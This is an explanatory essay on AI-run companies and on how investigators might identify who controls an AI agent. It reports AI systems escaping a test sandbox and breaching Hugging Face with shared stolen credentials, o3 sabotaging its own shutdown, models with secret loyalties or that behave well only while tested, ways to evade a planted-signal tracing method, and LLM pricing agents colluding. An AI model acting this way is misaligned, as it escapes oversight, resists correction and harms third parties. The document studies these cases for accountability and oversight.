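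Lawyers often object that a court would call the result absurd or find that legislators never meant to give software such powers. Bayern replies that legislators have been moving in this direction, for instance in Vermont, where an LLC may use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance. Bayern also questions who would sue, since someone who sells a house to a robot-operated LLC has been paid, and the LLC did not have to show its operating agreement. Other states would normally defer to the state of formation on a company's internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough.

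The argument that no one would sue to challenge an AI-run firm is stronger for private parties than for governments. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that states can dissolve the corporations they create, which gives them an off-switch for AI-run ones. However, a state has no reason to act until it knows that software runs the company, and dissolving the company does not by itself stop the program.

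Bayern's argument rests on the wording of statutes, and a court could reject it. This may not matter much in practice, because a company with one cooperative member who never interferes would work almost as well. Anyone who wanted to hide an AI-run factory would probably use that kind of company, since its paperwork would look like that of many other small companies.

Some places also have special legal forms for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which follow rules written as programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions that Wyoming has let DAOs form as LLCs since 2021 and that the Marshall Islands recognises them as legal persons under a 2022 act. In many DAOs, people who hold tokens vote on proposals. Others run automatically on code that people wrote, but fixed rules work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. An AI agent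 that decided what to do in those situations would have much of what Grossman and Hart call residual control.

### What people still do in the AI-run firms of 2026

An agent called Manfred reportedly registered its own company in May 2026. Registration mostly means filling in forms and paying a fee, and somebody presumably started the agent and gave it access to money. Whether Manfred controls the company depends on whether that person can still overrule it, which a registration certificate would not show.

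Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, is a clearer case. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, manages daily operations and hires employees. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage. It fits the definition of an AI-run firm. However, Luna still needs employees, and the people who set up the experiment can presumably end it.

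Delaware may go further and recognise an AI agent as a company's manager. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill that would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether that might include running a small nuclear power plant, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said "fair enough" but did not think a company would do it.

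AICs would exist only within a supervised 30-month trial. A Delaware company would apply to a state committee, name a human contact and swear that it could shut the agent down. If the committee approved, the applicant would form an AIC, give it enough capital and become its only member. The agent would then run the business and record each action. The member could change the agent's training or dissolve the AIC, and would have to run the business itself whenever there was no agent.

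John Nay, the head of the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. Under the draft bill, however, only the member could start a case to enforce the AIC's rights.

On paper, the member would clearly be the controller, but only companies and similar entities can apply for the trial, so the member would not be a person. The draft requires applicants to disclose the legal record of their key personnel but not to name their owners, although the committee could add a question about owners. An outsider could look up the AIC's member and purpose in a public certificate, but would then have to find out who was behind an ordinary Delaware company.

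The more informative records would be harder to get, because anything applicants gave the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. The regulators could still share it with other state agencies, federal agencies and some foreign authorities, so the restriction would affect journalists and outside researchers more than government analysts, as with Europe's registers of beneficial owners.

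The AIC's liability shield has been more controversial. If the AIC had enough capital, the member would generally not have to pay for harm the agent caused. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, finds the shield too generous. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI schemes. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, and legislators expect to consider it in 2027.

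Argentina's government has proposed a bill that would allow companies without human owners. President Javier Milei submitted the bill in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, explains that AI agents or robots could run a "non-human corporation", which could own assets and sign contracts without having human shareholders. The most autonomous version would still need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

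This would be a large change, because current Argentine law does not provfor a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, combines automated companies with human responsibility and the identification of real owners. Under the government's version, neither the representative nor the promoter has to make any business decisions. The representative could sign whatever the agent drafted, and the promoter's liability would relate to the company's formation, possibly years before it bought a factory.

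### Five possible controllers

Suppose an AI-run motor factory starts diverting motors to an unknown buyer. At least five parties could be responsible:

- **The owner** holds the shares and may have told the agent to do it.
- **The deployer** sets up the agent, writes its instructions and gives it access to accounts and machines. The deployer may be the owner or a service company that runs agents for many factories.
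- **The developer** trained the underlying AI model and can influence how it behaves for every customer.
- **An outsider** may have altered the model, stolen the deployer's password or planted instructions in documents that the agent reads.
- **The AI itself** may be pursuing an aim that no human gave it.

The developer and the outsider are especially hard to rule out because the model might have a secret loyalty, meaning that somebody has trained or altered it to advance a particular party's interests while it appears to serve its users. That party could be the developer's management, a single employee, or an outsider who tampered with the training data. The model might behave normally for months and favour that party only when something important was at stake, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. The party would not need to contact the factory, so investigators would have no messages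 to intercept.

Investigators can distinguish most pairs of candidates, at least in principle, by changing one thing at the factory and watching what happens.

| Pair | Observable difference |
|---|---|
| Owner or deployer | Whose instructions the agent follows when they conflict |
| Owner or developer | Whether unrelated firms with the same model also favour the unknown buyer |
| Owner or outsider | Whether the diversion stops after a change of passwords and a return to a clean copy of the model |
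| Owner or AI | Whether the agent obeys if the owner orders it to stop |
| Deployer or developer | Whether the diversion continues under another developer's model with the same instructions |
| Deployer or outsider | Whether the instructions came from the deployer's own staff and computers |
| Deployer or AI | Whether the diversion continues after a new deployer rewrites the instructions and keeps the model |
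| Developer or outsider | Whether the factory's copy of the model differs from the one the developer released; no difference if the outsider tampered with its training |
| Developer or AI | Whether the motors or profits reach anyone connected to the developer; otherwise perhaps none |
| Outsider or AI | Whether an untouched copy of the model does the same; no difference if the outsider tampered with its training |

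The tests are hard to carry out because most require access to the factory's systems, and an owner who is behind the diversion will not want to help. A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The owner and the AI can also share control, for example if the owner wants more profit and the AI decides that selling to the unknown buyer is the best way to get it.

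The developer and the AI are the hardest possible controllers to tell apart. A secret loyalty to the developer and an aim the model picked up by accident would both be in the trained model, and they would look alike until somebody collected the benefit. Before that, an analyst could say with some confidence that the cause was in the model, but not whom the model served.

### How an owner can become a machine's nominee

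Nominees usually know that they are following someone else's instructions, but the person named on an AI-run firm's papers may not. Suppose the motor factory's founder has stopped examining her agent's proposals. She still signs the contracts, and the register correctly names her as the beneficial owner. But if the agent has started to favour one buyer for reasons of its own, she is lending her name to its decisions as a nominee does, even though she would sincerely tell an inspector that she runs the company.

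An agent could also recruit a nominee who never had any control. It might pose as a foreign investor, write to a company-formation firm and pay a local resident to act as director. The resident would assume the investor existed and sign whatever arrived by email. A passport check would find nothing wrong, as with any nominee. *Human Indignity* discussed human figureheads for AI-controlled companies in 2018, when AI systems were much less able to arrange this themselves.

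An investigator could check how often the founder has rejected or changed a proposal in the past six months, and whether she can explain why the factory dropped a customer. A low number of rejections would not prove much, because the owner of a well-run factory may have little to object to. The investigator would learn more from what happens when she refuses an order the agent strongly favours. If the same buyer soon returns under another name and the agent accepts the order, she may have less control than she thinks.

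### Companies that copy themselves

In December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, examined companies of this kind, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports their argument that M-corps would have the rights of ordinary companies but escape much of the accountability, because there would be nobody to imprison.

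Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $1 million and carry a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so an M-corp run solely to maximize profit would break the rule. A human manager might make the same calculation and still refuse because of the risk of prison.

Copying would also make the fines less effective. Hoel and Aguirre describe thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands that do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Prosecutors who wanted to prove intent might have to search millions or even billions of documents of AI reasoning. Delaware's draft partly addresses the problem of proving intent by presuming that an agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences.

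This scenario fits money and software better than factories. People can already form and discard companies cheaply, as the owners of shadow tankers do. AI adds a competent manager for every new company at very little cost. But an M-corp can't copy a winding machine. It can transfer ownership of the machine to a sister company within hours, but the machine stays in a building where a court can seize it. For anyone watching for a buildup, the bigger worry is probably that one agent could manage twenty real workshops through twenty companies, with no human managers to notice that the workshops were working together.

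Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for its actions. They also propose a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and updated FATF standards that could cut M-corps off from banks. Banning AI personhood, as at least four American states have done, would not be enough, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company.

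Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of accountability. They argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, and that a legal form makes the agents' conduct visible and gives injured parties someone to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks if the United States does not offer such a form. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar company form that would tie AI agents' actions to human owners. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, likewise treats legal personhood as a practical tool for cases where the law cannot satisfactorily attribute an AI system's actions to its developer, operator or user.

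This argument has some merit, because an AIC would have to carry the label in its name, log its actions and keep enough capital to pay claims, while an ordinary LLC with a passive member has none of these duties. But a controller who wanted to hide would use the ordinary LLC, so the AIC would mostly make honest companies easier to see. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* also points out that the plan's two advocates are the official who would run it and the founder whose firm is building it.

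In *Should AIs be people too?*, also from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) argues against AI personhood, warning that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks and let it fail. This fear is reasonable, but Brakel also says that every corporate decision can be traced to an identifiable human director. The stranded tanker off Oman, whose owner had already dissolved, suggests that human-run companies are often less accountable than that.

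Courts can sometimes make a person pay damages without establishing who was in control. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law helps people after they have been harmed but provides no early warning.

Requiring a human with real control could give such a warning, but only if that person exercises it. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to be the accountable human. Professional nominees already sell a similar service, and some people would probably risk prosecution for a high enough fee. Regulators could limit how many companies one person may answer for, since nobody can direct two hundred factories, but a careful controller would then hire two hundred people. That would cost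 more and create two hundred sets of regular payments to people with no other role in the business, which investigators with access to bank records might be able to find.

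## Tracing an AI agent to whoever stands behind it

The tests that separate an owner from a deployer, a developer or the AI itself all require a particular agent to examine. Investigators may not know which agent that is, or how many there are. The agent that runs the motor factory might start a copy of itself to negotiate copper prices, bring in a cheaper model from another company to check invoices, and shut both down within the hour. If a crate of motors is later found with an army, the agent that accepted the order may no longer exist.

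In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib explain why the usual ways of telling people apart fail for AI agents. An agent has no body, and a single conversation with a model can shift between chips in data centres on different continents. Agents built on rival companies' models can work together on one task. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time, with no obvious moment when the old agent ends and a new one begins. Copies are also hard to count, because they may share only the model or also the instructions and memories. Watching the agents doesn't settle the count either, since two of them can behave alike while pursuing different aims.

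### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but it did not know who had sent the agents or which model they used.

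The agents were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and broke out of the test environment to look for material that would help them pass. They compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and made the connection the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the public announcement came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. For about a week, Hugging Face had traces of the attack and OpenAI had the agents' logs, but nobody had matched them.

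OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. They knew whose agents these were, but knowing this did not alert them to how serious the agents' behaviour was.

Even after OpenAI came forward, it was hard to say which agent had carried out the attack. Two models took part, in separate test runs, and the agents left one another messages, tools and credentials on a shared software server. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the server for the others. OpenAI was the agents' principal and could have ended the test, but its staff did not choose the target or direct the attack. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker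 (2026) quotes the security researcher Alan Woodward, who thinks the agent cheated at the task it was given rather than going rogue.

The law can sometimes proceed without resolving this. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one. According to the summary of the complaint in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing such models without adequate safeguards.

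### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two ways to identify the AI behind an action. Thin identity ties an agent's action to a human principal, such as the person or company that deployed the agent. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. In the Hugging Face case, investigators had established thin identity by 20 July. Thick identity is much less clear, because it depends on whether agents that pooled their discoveries across separate runs were one agent or many.

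Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want thick identity because a principal may be abroad, bankrupt or unable to watch every decision. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker as well as the shop. They argue that losing money or computing power makes any goal harder to reach, so penalties could also deter AI agents, whether or not the agents feel anything, provided the right agent is penalized.

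They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, although the two cases look the same from outside.

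The motor factory could pass the thin test but fail the thick one. Its owner has verified her identity, and every order carries the company's credentials, so anyone can trace a shipment to her. Three agents handle sales, purchasing and scheduling through one shared login. The sales agent has started to favour the unknown buyer and occasionally makes short-lived copies of itself to take the orders. The log records only that the company accepted them, so when an inspector complains, the owner replaces the wrong agent, the one that handles scheduling, and the diversion continues.

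Evidence on how models treat their own copies is limited. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so somewhat more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. That is possible, but small changes of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons. The question matters a great deal for warning purposes, because copies that treat one another's success as their own could run twenty factories as a single agent.

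### A company designed for agents to run

The paper's remedy is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It resembles the company in Delaware's draft bill, but its human owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record.

When someone forms an A-corp, a managing agent receives a private digital key. An action counts as the company's only if it is signed with this key or with a more limited token issued by the keyholder. At the motor factory, the managing agent might give one agent a token to read stock levels and another a token to spend up to $10,000 on copper before Friday. The copper supplier's software would check the signature against a national register in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks a website, and reject an order above the limit. The supplier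 would not need to know how many agents the factory has. An investigator could later trace the token back to the managing agent's key, the company and its owners. The company couldn't blame a disobedient subordinate agent, because the law would recognise only the company.

This would provide thin identity, as long as the named owners are the real ones. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that many people would not join voluntarily, because some prefer anonymity and some of their trading partners would prefer not to ask. The law would therefore have to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them, at least in high-risk fields. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three criticise Argentina's bill for requiring the word "Automatizada" in a company's name but not the register, the keys or the disclosure of owners.

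Their route to thick identity relies on scarcity. An agent needs money, energy and above all computing power, whatever its goal, and it would hold these through an A-corp. A managing agent would have good reason to share its full powers only with agents that have the same goals, because any others could spend the company's assets on their own projects and the law would treat the spending as valid. It could still employ agents it trusted less by giving them narrow tokens and compensating them with the use of some of the company's resources. Managers who misjudged this would ruin their companies. The surviving A-corps would each behave like one agent with coherent goals, without anyone having to look inside the models.

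This argument is ingenious, but nobody has tested it on real companies. In response to sceptics, the paper cites an interactive simulation in which language models adapt to legal penalties. That is evidence that agents respond to incentives, but not that their companies become coherent. Selection could also be too slow. Human firms sometimes survive for years with managers who steal from them, while diverting motors might take only six weeks.

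Coherent goals can also be dangerous. If all the agents at the motor factory favour the unknown buyer, and the buyer pays on time, the factory will prosper. The pressure towards coherence would then make the diversion more reliable.

The paper considers a version of this worry, the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. It replies that A-corps would lead agents to gather resources where authorities can find and confiscate them. A lawful way to get richer would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have reason to resist a rebel. The first reply is the most useful, because a factory listed in a public register is easier to seize than one owned through a chain of shell companies. But a court needs grounds to seize it, and there may be none until the AI stops behaving well. The last reply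 depends on the other companies having different goals, which is doubtful if they run copies of the same model or if someone has given that model a secret loyalty.

Agents could also set up many companies. *How to Count AIs* answers in a footnote that registering and funding each A-corp costs money, and that a business split into too many pieces is hard to run. It points out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would set up millions of companies, but it doesn't rule out twenty. Each motor workshop needs its own building and machines anyway, so a separate company adds very little to the cost, and tanker owners already find it worthwhile to have one company per ship. An official who counted each A-corp as one agent would count twenty, even though, judged by their goals, there might be only one.

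### Agent identifiers and know-your-agent checks

Less ambitious tools are already in development, including agent identifiers, which are credentials that let a website, bank or supplier recognise a particular piece of software. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that a service has to establish both that the agent is the software it claims to be and that a human user has given it permission to act.

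Agents often act under their users' logins, so a copper supplier may not be able to tell whether a factory's owner or her agent placed an order. South recommends credentials that identify the agent separately from the person it acts for. Tracing gets harder when an agent passes work to other agents, because there is no clear way to narrow the permissions at each step. A popular protocol for connecting agents to outside tools has let any program register itself, which creates large numbers of anonymous clients. People who face thousands of permission requests may approve them by reflex, so a record of the owner's consent would not prove that she made a decision.

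Know-your-agent checks are named after the know-your-customer checks that banks perform. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that once agents can make payments, market participants need to know who authorised an action, what limits applied, and how to reconstruct it afterwards. One agent may rely on a model, a data supplier, a digital wallet and further agents, all controlled by different companies. Each important step therefore has to be checked against what the principal allowed, not just the first agent's permission.

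*Law at the Speed of AI* finds that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was valid. It proposes an independent register linking each agent to an identified legal person, along with rules that software would check each time the agent acts. A know-your-agent check, like a passport check, could still identify only a nominee and not the person the nominee is acting for.

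### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

All these schemes need the deployer to register or carry a credential. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works without the deployer's help. It involves five parties: a victim who notices harmful behaviour, the agent, its deployer, the vendor that hosts the underlying model, and an authority such as the police. The authority can see what the agent does but not which account pays for it. The vendor can see the account and the text going into the model but not what the agent does in the world.

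To link an agent to the account running it, the authority places a recognisable signal in something the agent will read and notes the time. It then asks AI vendors to search their logs for that signal within a narrow time window. An investigator at the motor factory could send a price enquiry with an unusual reference number, and the vendor would look for the account whose agent had just read it. The vendor runs the search itself, so the investigator does not see other customers' conversations.

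A reference number works well when the deployer isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation or a server's reply, although ordinary processing sometimes removed codes from web pages before the model saw them. A deployer who expects a search can alter what the agent reads, so Chocron and colleagues also tried signals in the meaning or style of a text, such as a caller's mood combined with a particular topic. Any one of these signals also appears in many innocent conversations, so the authority plants several at once, and the vendor reports a match if it finds most of them.

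The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, on real web pages and on an agent solving 15 purpose-built hacking exercises. The results below are for five planted properties. The vendor had to find three of them in conversations and four in the other two settings.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
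| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

A false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would still give the vendor about 150 innocent conversations to rule out if 10,000 unrelated conversations were active in the time window. With nine planted properties and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 conversations, but the vendor then found only 79 per cent of the marked ones. The web and hacking results may also somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more material to analyse. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

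Evading detection could seriously disrupt a factory's business. In a separate test with nine properties, targeted rewriting cut detection in conversations from 100 to 84.7 per cent, but it also removed 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers in the messages. A sales agent that lost a quarter of the numbers in its customers' orders would soon drive those customers away. Ignoring every suspicious conversation instead would have meant discarding 84 per cent of the ordinary ones.

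The method depends on a vendor that keeps logs and searches them honestly, and it does not cover agents that run on the deployer's own computers. Chocron and colleagues argue that most capable agents, even those used by criminals, use hosted models. A factory's agent may be an exception. Hugging Face analysed its intruder's logs on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, after the safety filters on hosted models had blocked the work. Scheduling a winding line is probably easier than analysing those logs, so a controller who wanted to stay hidden could run a weaker model locally and leave no account to find.

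### What an investigator would learn at an AI-run factory

| Method | What it could reveal at the motor factory | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which software placed an order, and under whose login | Whether the owner knew about the order |
| Know-your-agent check | Who authorised the agent, and within what limits | Whether that person is a nominee |
| A-corp certificate | The company, its declared owners and each grant of authority | Whether other companies' agents share the same goals |
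| Planted signal | The account that pays for the model | Who instructs the account holder |

Tracing an agent to an account does not establish who controls the agent. The account behind the motor factory might belong to a service company that runs agents for forty honest factories, or to a nominee with a credit card. An outsider might also have hijacked the account holder's agent.

The planted signal still has an advantage over the other methods, because a hidden controller can prepare the credentials and ownership papers in advance but doesn't write the vendor's logs. These logs also contain the instructions the agent received, so an investigator with a court order could check whether anyone told it to favour the unknown buyer. If the deployer's instructions did so, the investigator can ask who wrote them. If nothing in the logs mentions the buyer, the cause may lie in the model itself,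 and the account holder may not be able to explain it either.

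## Separate firms that act as one

Investigators who trace an agent to an account learn something about one firm. If somebody has spread a buildup over twenty workshops, investigators also need to know whether one controller directs all twenty. They rarely see a controller's decisions, but they usually see several firms doing the same thing at about the same time, which can also happen without common direction.

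### Five explanations for the same week

Suppose the twenty motor workshops have different owners on paper and AI agents run all of them. For years they have sold to anyone who paid. Then, in a single week, all twenty stop selling to anyone who is not already a regular customer.

Under common direction, one controller ordered the halt. Under explicit collusion, separate controllers agreed to it, perhaps to create a shortage and raise prices. Under tacit collusion, there is no agreement, but each workshop holds back because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it doesn't. Common shareholders, who hold stakes in several of the workshops, may give no orders, but managers have less reason to compete hard against firms that their own shareholders also own. The workshops may also have reached the same decision independently because they run the same AI model or face the same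 copper price.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Common direction | The workshops keep producing, and the motors go to buyers connected to the controller. Outsiders cannot buy even at double the price. |
| Explicit collusion | Sales resume at a higher price. Some workshops secretly accept good offers, and the others complain or punish them. |
| Tacit collusion | One workshop resumes sales at a higher price and the others follow. A price cut by one leads to cuts by the rest. |
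| Common shareholders | Competition stays weak for as long as the shareholdings last. Workshops without those shareholders go back to selling. |
| Same model or same prices | Unconnected firms elsewhere with the same model or the same costs also stop. Sales resume when copper gets cheaper or the vendor changes the model. |

The timing is evidence against common shareholders as the explanation, because their influence is usually too slow and diffuse to stop twenty firms in a week. An investigator could test some of the other explanations by having an ordinary-looking customer offer one workshop double the price. A cartel member would be tempted to accept, while a workshop whose controller wants the motors would refuse. An honest workshop with a full order book would also refuse, so the investigator would need to know how busy the workshop was.

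### When the law treats several firms as one

Takeover rules have to deal with buyers who split a large shareholding among several names. Under the British rules, people act in concert if they cooperate, under "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)", to gain or consolidate control of a company or to defeat a bid for it (Takeover Panel, *Instrument 2022 6B*, 2022). The Panel, which regulates takeovers in Britain, treats them as a single person (HSF Kramer, *Acting in concert under the UK Takeover Code*, 2023). If their combined holding reaches 30 per cent, they may have to make a cash offer to all the other shareholders (A&O Shearman, *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors*).

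For example, if each of the twenty workshops bought 2 per cent of a listed magnet maker, each would be far below the threshold, but together they would hold 40 per cent. The Takeover Panel would not always have to show that they had an understanding. Its *RS2022 2* (2022) describes a presumption that a company acts in concert with any company under the same control. Somebody would still have to know that the control is shared. The test also concerns control of a target company, so it wouldn't apply to workshops that only stopped selling motors. American investment screening has a similar rule for foreign investors who informally agree to vote together.

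In competition cases, courts and authorities consider whether companies form a single economic unit. In the EU, a parent company and its subsidiary are one unit if the parent exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct in the market. The courts presume this when the parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary's shares. In other cases the competition authority has to prove it, for instance from instructions or shared managers. The authority can then fine the parent for what the subsidiary did. But companies within a single unit cannot form an illegal cartel, because only one party is making decisions. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1984 for a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary.

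Common direction is therefore a defence against a charge of price-fixing. If a competition authority accused the twenty workshops of running a cartel, they might avoid liability by proving that one person directs them all. A controller with a dangerous purpose would presumably rather pay the fine than reveal that control.

### Common shareholders and the "super-entity"

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) is the best-known attempt to measure how far shareholdings concentrate control. It starts with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and follows the shareholdings up and down from each, producing a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million ownership links.

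They then estimated how much economic value each shareholder controls. In the simplest version, anyone with more than half of a firm's shares has full control of it and the other shareholders have none. A shareholder's total is

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼ,

where *C*ᵢⱼ is shareholder *i*'s control over firm *j*, *v*ⱼ is that firm's revenue, and *c*ⱼ is the value that the firm controls through its own shareholdings. This rule would credit the buyer with a 13 per cent economic share of the motor factory with controlling all of it, which is correct. The researchers also had to adjust the calculation for firms that own shares in each other, because the basic formula counts their control several times over.

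Vitali and colleagues found that 737 shareholders, or 0.61 per cent, held 80 per cent of the control over the corporations' value. A group of 147 corporations, which they call an economic "super-entity", held nearly 40 per cent of the control and almost fully controlled itself through its members' shareholdings in one another. Three-quarters of the firms in the network's core were financial intermediaries.

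That name suggests common direction, but the study has no evidence of it. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no research had shown whether the group ever acted as a bloc. They infer control from shareholdings alone. Many financial firms hold shares for clients without trying to run the companies, although the paper cites some evidence that they do exert influence. A fund manager who votes on directors at thousands of companies has little say over which customers a factory supplies. The result holds under three models of control, but all three start from shareholdings, so their agreement doesn't answer this objection. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, a 2026 paper, uses a related network approach to trace control over companies such as Enel, the Italian energy group, through chains of intermediaries.

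The method would miss a controller who used a different nominee for each workshop, as a company register would. It would also make two large companies look closely connected if the same pension funds had invested in both.

### Pricing algorithms that coordinate without an agreement

Separate agents can also coordinate without a common shareholder, and most of the evidence concerns prices. In a typical experiment, firms in a simulated market repeatedly set prices and see what their rivals charged. At the competitive price, no firm could earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price would give the firms the highest combined profit.

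*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four firms, each of which earns about 0.08 per period at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. If one firm undercuts the monopoly price of 2.05 by charging 1.50, it earns 0.34 that period, a gain of about 0.14. But if the others respond by dropping to the competitive price, it earns about 0.12 less in each later period than at the monopoly price, so two periods of retaliation outweigh the gain. A firm that expects retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even if it has never communicated with the others.

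The results from before 2025 are now historical, because the AI systems studied are obsolete. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues studied two sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually learns which ones work best. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe how such programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. The programs punished price cuts for several periods, less severely each time. But they needed long and costly training, and later researchers argued that some of the apparent collusion arose because the programs had not tried enough alternatives.

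Evidence from real firms includes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Lee reports that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This evidence is more realistic than a simulation but gives less information about what the software was doing.

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4, a language model that needed no training for the task. In late 2023 and early 2024, they ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each, for 300 periods per run. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the version that repeated the importance of profit, and results were less extreme under the version that mentioned selling more by pricing lower.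 When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes, the agent charged substantially more. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Another early experiment is closer to the workshops' refusal to sell. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, a 2024 paper, language-model agents sold two products and divided the market between them without communicating. According to Lee, each withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply.

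### What newer experiments add

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coordination survives when sellers differ. Most of the agents used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, while a short-sighted one mainly pursued immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
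| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One with a larger model, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

If this pattern continues, twenty workshops would find it very hard to sustain tacit collusion. A long halt by all twenty would then suggest an agreement, a common controller or a shared cause. But Keppo and colleagues tested no more than five sellers, and their results may not apply to other models.

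Lee's experiment gives a reason for caution about the model. It used inexpensive models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The following index measures how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms achieved:

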